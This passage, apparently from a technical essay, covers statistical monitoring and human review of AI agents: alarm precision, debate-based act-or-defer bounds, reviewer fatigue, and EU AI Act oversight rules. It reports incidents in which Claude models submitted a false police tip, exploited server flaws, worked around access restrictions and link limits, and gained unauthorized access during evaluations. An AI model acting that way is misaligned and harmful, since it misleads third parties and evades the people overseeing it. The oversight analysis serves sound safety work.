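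The guarantee covers all future cases, including those that a person reviews, so it doesn't limit selective risk. An extension handles a change between calibration and use, but only if the operator knows how much more or less likely each kind of case has become. The bookkeeper doesn't know this at turn 21.

### Acting on a debate between models

Conformal Social Choice, the debate system described in the first section, guarantees coverage over all questions at any round chosen in advance, but it does not guarantee accuracy on the questions it acts on.

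Wang and colleagues found that answers reached late in a debate were less reliable. On engineering questions with a 95% coverage target, 219 questions reached a one-answer set in the first two rounds, and 97% of those answers were right. Another 36 reached one in the last two rounds, and 29 of those answers (81%) were right. The late group is small, but a single accuracy figure for all one-answer sets would not show this difference.

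The rule's ability to separate right from wrong unanimous answers also varied by subject. In law, it would have escalated 97.5% of the wrong ones and 95.9% of the right ones, so it was hardly better than sending everything to a person. In mathematics, it would have escalated almost none of the right ones, but also only four of the 35 wrong ones.

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the system acts and is wrong, which is closer to selective risk. The bound holds even when the system itself chooses the round at which to stop.

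1. Describe the debate by two numbers, the average probability of the leading answer and its lead over the runner-up.
2. Find the k most similar past debates at the same round, and compute the share in which the leading answer was right.
3. Subtract one correction for differences between those debates and the current one, and another for chance.
4. Repeat this for several values of k and keep the highest result. Act if it is at least 1 − α. If no round reaches this level, send the question to a person.

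The probability of a wrong action is at most β = δ + α + ε, where δ covers failures of the statistical bound, α is the error risk accepted when acting, and ε covers information lost by reducing the debate to two numbers. The rounds of one debate may depend on each other in any way, but the bound assumes that past and new questions are exchangeable, that the correction for differences is large enough, and that ε is correct. The operator can look for signs that these assumptions fail but cannot prove that they hold.

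The error rate among the questions on which the system acts is at most α + ε + δ/p, where p is the share of such questions. In the experiments, δ was 3%, ε was 2%, and k, the number of past debates, was at most 512. With 512 debates, the correction for chance is 7.6 percentage points, so even if the leading answer was right in all of them, the lower bound on accuracy is only 92.4%. Adding δ and ε, these settings can't support a total error budget below about 12.6%.

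The budgets in the main experiments were much larger. The table compares them with the error rate at the last round, which is roughly the rate the operator would get by always acting.

| Questions | Error rate at last round | Budget β | Share escalated | Error rate when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 5% | 22% | 24.5% | 2.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 8% | 33% | 15.6% | 3.6% |
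| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional subjects) | 16% | 38% | 28.9% | 6.1% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 24% | 31% | 72.1% | 11.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 28% | 77% | 46.7% | 17.5% |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 34% | 76% | 91.0% | 29.7% |

A system that always acted at the last round would have stayed within the budget on all six sets, so the guarantee explains little of the low error rates. They came from how often the method escalated. On MMLU-Pro, escalating 29 of every 100 questions reduced wrong actions from about 16 to 4.4 per 100. On LogiQA, the method reduced them from about 24 to 3.2 but escalated 72 of every 100 questions.

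Simple confidence thresholds can do about as well as the budgeted method. When Wang and colleagues tuned two other rules to escalate the same share of questions, accuracy differed by at most 1.6 percentage points on the four sets they compared. The budgeted method has the advantage of deriving the threshold from a stated budget before deployment.

Both debate systems also have an easier task than the bookkeeper's assistant, because all rounds of a debate concern one question and end in one action. In the bookkeeper's session, each turn adds a new entry that may depend on earlier mistakes.

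## What human reviewers need from the signal

An error bound on unreviewed outputs covers only those outputs, so a person has to review the rest, and someone also has to respond to every alarm. How much harm reviewers can prevent depends on how many cases reach them, how early the cases arrive, and what evidence comes with them.

### Alarms per day

Suppose a service handles 1,000 sessions a day, of which 50 fail, and its monitor has a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 60%. The monitor then raises about 78 alarms a day, of which 30 are real and about 48 are false. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 39%, and it misses the other 20 failures.

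Reviewers notice the precision, not the false alarm rate. The next table shows how it changes with the number of failing sessions.

| Failing sessions per 1,000 | False alarms | Real alarms | Precision | Missed failures | Failure rate without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.5 | 6 | 11% | 4 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 30 | 39% | 20 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 45 | 60 | 57% | 40 | 4.5% |
| 200 | 40 | 120 | 75% | 80 | 9.5% |

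If a better model reduces failures from 50 a day to 10, the monitor works as well as before, but nearly nine in ten alarms are now false.

If the staff have time to review only 40 of the 78 alarms and pick them at random, they reach about 15 of the 30 real ones, so 35 of the 50 failures go unreviewed. A stricter threshold would produce fewer alarms but miss more failures. The verifier from the earlier examples, which flags 70% of wrong entries and 5% of right ones, shows the trade-off. Suppose accuracy drops to 60% at turn 21 in the 50 failing sessions and stays at 90% in the others.

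| Alarm goes off at | Reviews per day | Precision | Failures caught | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7th flag | 201 | 19% | 39 | 11 |
| 8th flag | 110 | 29% | 32 | 18 |
| 9th flag | 58 | 42% | 24 | 26 |
| 10th flag | 29 | 57% | 17 | 33 |
| 11th flag | 15 | 71% | 10 | 40 |

Reviewers who can check 40 alarms a day find about 17 failures if they choose at random from the 58 alarms raised at the ninth flag. They find the same number with 11 fewer reviews if they check all 29 alarms raised at the tenth flag, but each alarm comes later in its session.

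A limit on the false alarm rate also limits the workload if the operator knows the failure rate. In the original example, the average can't exceed 97.5 alarms a day, which is 5% of the 950 successful sessions plus all 50 failing ones. The daily number varies, with a standard deviation of about 8 if sessions are independent, so a team that can handle 78 alarms is overloaded on almost half of all days. The team would need capacity for about 92 alarms to handle the load on 95% of days. A model update can invalidate these figures. At the 75% false alarm rate that Dubey measured after switching models, the service would have more than 700 false alarms a day.

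Neither coverage guarantees nor bounds on selective risk limit the workload, since a system can satisfy both by sending nearly everything to a person.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, start with a reliability target for the agent and its reviewers together, then search for the cheapest oversight policy that meets it and test that policy on new cases. Their example is auditing patient records to answer questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives a verdict with evidence and a confidence level, and the policy determines which audits go to a clinician.

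The test covered 16 agent systems and 750 cases. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. At 1,000 audits a day, GPT-5.4 would therefore need 96 more reviews than Sonnet 5, presumably because its confidence was a poorer guide to which verdicts were wrong. The target is an average over reviewed and unreviewed cases, so it doesn't limit selective risk.

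### Time to act before an irreversible step

A false police tip shows how late detection can come. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, groups such actions by Claude models into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server,
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website,
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and
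- using link shorteners to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to generate and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it filled out the form as if it might have information about a case.

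The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days after it happened, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic described the impact of the cases in its report as minimal. The website's records listed this tip as spam, so it never reached investigators and the police couldn't have warned Anthropic about it.

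A single submission caused the incident. The betting tests described earlier typically need about ten labels to detect even a large drop in accuracy, so they would have raised an alarm too late even if each label had arrived immediately. A check before submission could have prevented the tip. After the discovery, Anthropic added a validation step for future tests and turned off internet access during all internal testing.

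None of the guarantees in the earlier sections ensures that an alarm comes before a particular irreversible step. With an anytime-valid guarantee, a reviewer can act on the first alarm without increasing the false alarm rate, but that alarm may come too late. Long-run guarantees give even less protection, because the errors they allow can all fall on the last few turns.

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant files a tax return right after turn 30. An alarm triggered by the ninth flag goes off in 49% of the sessions in which accuracy drops at turn 21, but it goes off before the filing in only 7% of those sessions.

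If the operator knows when the irreversible step will happen, the alarm needs to cover only the turns before it. About 5% of successful sessions reach seven flags by turn 30, so the operator could set the alarm to go off at the seventh flag and turn it off after the filing. It would then go off in time in 14 of 50 failing sessions (28%). The other 36 returns would still be filed, so a person should approve the filing whatever the monitor's score.

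### A known miss rate

In the original example, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of failure only from 5% to 2.2%, though reviewers might take it as a sign that a session is fine. Limiting missed failures requires a threshold calibrated on failing sessions instead of successful ones. Schirmer and colleagues can also set their single threshold this way. In the flag example, missing fewer than ten of the 50 failures would take more than 200 reviews a day.

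A miss rate measured on past failures is also uncertain. If a monitor catches 30 of 50 failing sessions, its estimated miss rate of 40% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Random audits of sessions without an alarm can reveal new kinds of failure, but they must cover many sessions. If 2.2% of these sessions fail, an audit of 50 has a 33% chance of finding no failures.

Even a well-measured miss rate covers only the sessions the monitor receives. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security evaluations. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set from evaluations that also had internet access. The fourth case, from January 2026, was in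 that set, so a more sensitive scan of the original transcripts would not have found it. Anthropic identified the missing transcripts in August, while assembling material for the evaluation group METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar severity. Human reviewers would have needed about 153,000 hours to do this at one minute per transcript. A search for rare incidents can therefore require an automated second review even when the first scan flags less than 2% of transcripts, and that second review has its own unknown miss rate.

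### Evidence that locates the problem

An alarm calibrated on whole sessions indicates only that a session looks more like a failure than most successful sessions do. The reviewer still has to find the mistake, which is rarely in the latest output.

Reviewers can use the verifier's individual flags to narrow their search for mistakes. In a session where accuracy drops at turn 21, the assistant makes ten mistakes on average, and the verifier flags seven of them along with one or two correct entries. If the alarm is raised at the ninth flag, the service has 58 alarms a day, and reviewers who checked only flagged entries would check about 520 a day instead of up to 2,300 in full sessions. They would miss three of the ten mistakes, and unflagged entries made just before the alarm may also be worth checking.

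Finding mistakes doesn't prove the alarm was right. Even in sessions where accuracy stays at 90%, about 61% of flagged entries are wrong. A reviewer who counts every alarm with at least one mistake as real would greatly overestimate the alarm's precision. The operator has to define in advance how many errors, or which ones, make a session a failure.

Prediction sets give the most specific evidence because they narrow the possible answers for one turn to a shortlist, as in the debate system of Wang and colleagues. The threshold limits the length of the list. The bookkeeper's threshold of 0.70 allows at most three accounts, while a threshold of 0.88 allows up to eight. The correct account may still be missing, so the reviewer must be able to choose one that isn't on the list.

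Sequential tests can suggest when a problem began. If a separate bet starts at each turn, the one with the most wealth points to a likely starting turn. The false alarm guarantee covers only the alarm and not this estimate, so the reviewer should treat that turn as a place to start reading.

### A default while nobody is available

If reviewers work eight hours a day and alarms arrive evenly around the clock, about 52 of the 78 daily alarms go off while nobody is there. About 20 of these are real. The operator has to decide beforehand whether those sessions continue, pause or end.

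The signal's precision helps an operator decide whether to pause a session after an alarm, though statistical guarantees don't settle the choice. At a precision of 39%, there are about 1.6 false alarms for every real one, so pausing every session with an alarm is worthwhile if letting a failing session continue does more than 1.6 times as much harm as pausing a healthy one. If only 1% of sessions fail, the ratio rises to about 8. The operator can reduce the harm from pausing by blocking only irreversible steps and letting the rest of the work continue.

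Some methods default to caution. Conformal Selective Acting sends every output to a person until it has certified a threshold, and the adaptive update produces sets containing every possible answer after several misses. These defaults prevent harm only if the system waits for the reviewer's response.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter default for model evaluations. A classifier monitors for unexpected internet access and aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When it flags such an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. If that person is away, the investigation is delayed, but the action stays blocked.

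Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions without asking the user. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Counts like these are easy to understand, but they limit false alarms only if someone calibrates them on successful sessions. Longer sessions also have more chances to reach 20 blocks.

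### How well people review

All the calculations so far assume that reviewers recognize every problem they see. Suppose they recognize only 80% of the failing sessions that trigger an alarm. They then catch 24 of the 50 failures instead of 30, so the power falls from 60% for the monitor alone to 48% for the monitor and reviewers together. Reviewer mistakes also affect bounds on average risk. In the earlier example of 1,000 entries, reviewers corrected every mistake in the 600 entries they checked. If those 600 contained 150 mistakes and reviewers caught 80% of them, the overall error rate would be 8% instead of 5%.

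Coding agents provide some data on how carefully people review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code by default asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Over time this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published when it made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026.

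A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most commands are safe. The software vendor Hyrax reports more direct evidence from Anthropic's comparison of manual and automated review. Human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic develops the classifier, and a classifier that blocked every command would score 100% on this measure. The catch rate can therefore overstate how well a strict classifier performs, but this doesn't explain the low human score.

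The testers also got worse the longer they reviewed. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Reviewers can therefore drift within a session too, and a bound that treats their verdicts as correct labels does not account for this.

Claude Code users seem to read some requests more carefully than others. According to Hyrax, they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans are rarer and contain more to disagree with, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. But it fits the idea that people review a few substantial questions better than a long series of routine ones. A monitor that sends 29 alarms at 57% precision might therefore work better in practice than one that sends 201 at 19%, even though it flags fewer failures.

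Experienced users give Claude more freedom but also interrupt it more often. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. For users with about 750 sessions, the share was above 40%, according to Blockchain News. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from about 5% to 9%.

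The rise in interruptions suggests that users who no longer approve each action may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, so these figures don't necessarily show over-reliance. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, adds that part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had. The figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments, but an operator can measure this by inserting past sessions with known faults into the review queue. With 100 such sessions and a true detection rate of 80%, the estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

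### What a stopped session hides

Stopping every session that triggers an alarm distorts the observed failure rate. In the original example, about 922 sessions finish and 20 of them fail, so the observed rate is 2.2% instead of 5%. The operator can't tell from these outcomes alone whether the monitor prevented failures or the tasks were easier than usual.

The reviewer's verdict provides only part of the missing information. The reviewer can count the mistakes made before the alarm but may not know whether the assistant would have corrected them later. Having just seen an alarm may also make the reviewer more likely to conclude that the session was failing.

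Letting a random share of these sessions continue, as suggested earlier for recalibration, also measures precision directly. If 10% continue, 30 days give about 230 outcomes, enough to estimate precision with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. About three more sessions would fail each day, so a person should still have to approve any irreversible step.

Without such a sample, the false alarm rate climbs quickly. Suppose the operator calibrates the threshold to a 5% limit using all successful sessions, then recalibrates every month using only those that finished without an alarm. These are the 95% with the lowest maximum scores, and the new threshold cuts off the top 5% of them. The true false alarm rate is then 9.75%. It reaches 14.3% after the second recalibration and 43% after the tenth, although each recalibration appears to meet the 5% limit. In a service with 950 successful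 sessions a day, daily false alarms would rise from 48 to about 410.

When a person steps in without ending the session, the intervention changes what happens next, so the operator has to run or simulate sessions again to test a different review policy. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish this case from review of finished work, where the operator can test different policies by replaying saved sessions.

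An operator can work out from saved sessions when the first alarm would have gone off, because nobody would have intervened before then. After that alarm, reviewers' corrections may change both the assistant's errors and the verifier's scores, and saved sessions don't include those effects. A false alarm limit calibrated on uninterrupted sessions therefore covers only the first alarm. To extend the same guarantee to later alarms, the operator needs past sessions in which reviewers responded to alarms as they will in new ones.

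### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires organizations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

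Article 14 applies from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates from August 2, 2026 and August 2, 2027.

Article 14 doesn't require statistical guarantees or set limits on false alarms, missed failures or detection delay. It requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and obliges providers to state accuracy metrics in the instructions. A provider could use a monitor's measured false alarm rate and power as evidence that oversight works. But a monitor with a proven 5% false alarm rate could still fall short of Article 14 if reviewers can't interpret its alarms or can't stop the system. Ordinary bookkeeping isn't a listed high-risk use,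 so Article 14 would probably not apply to the bookkeeper's assistant.
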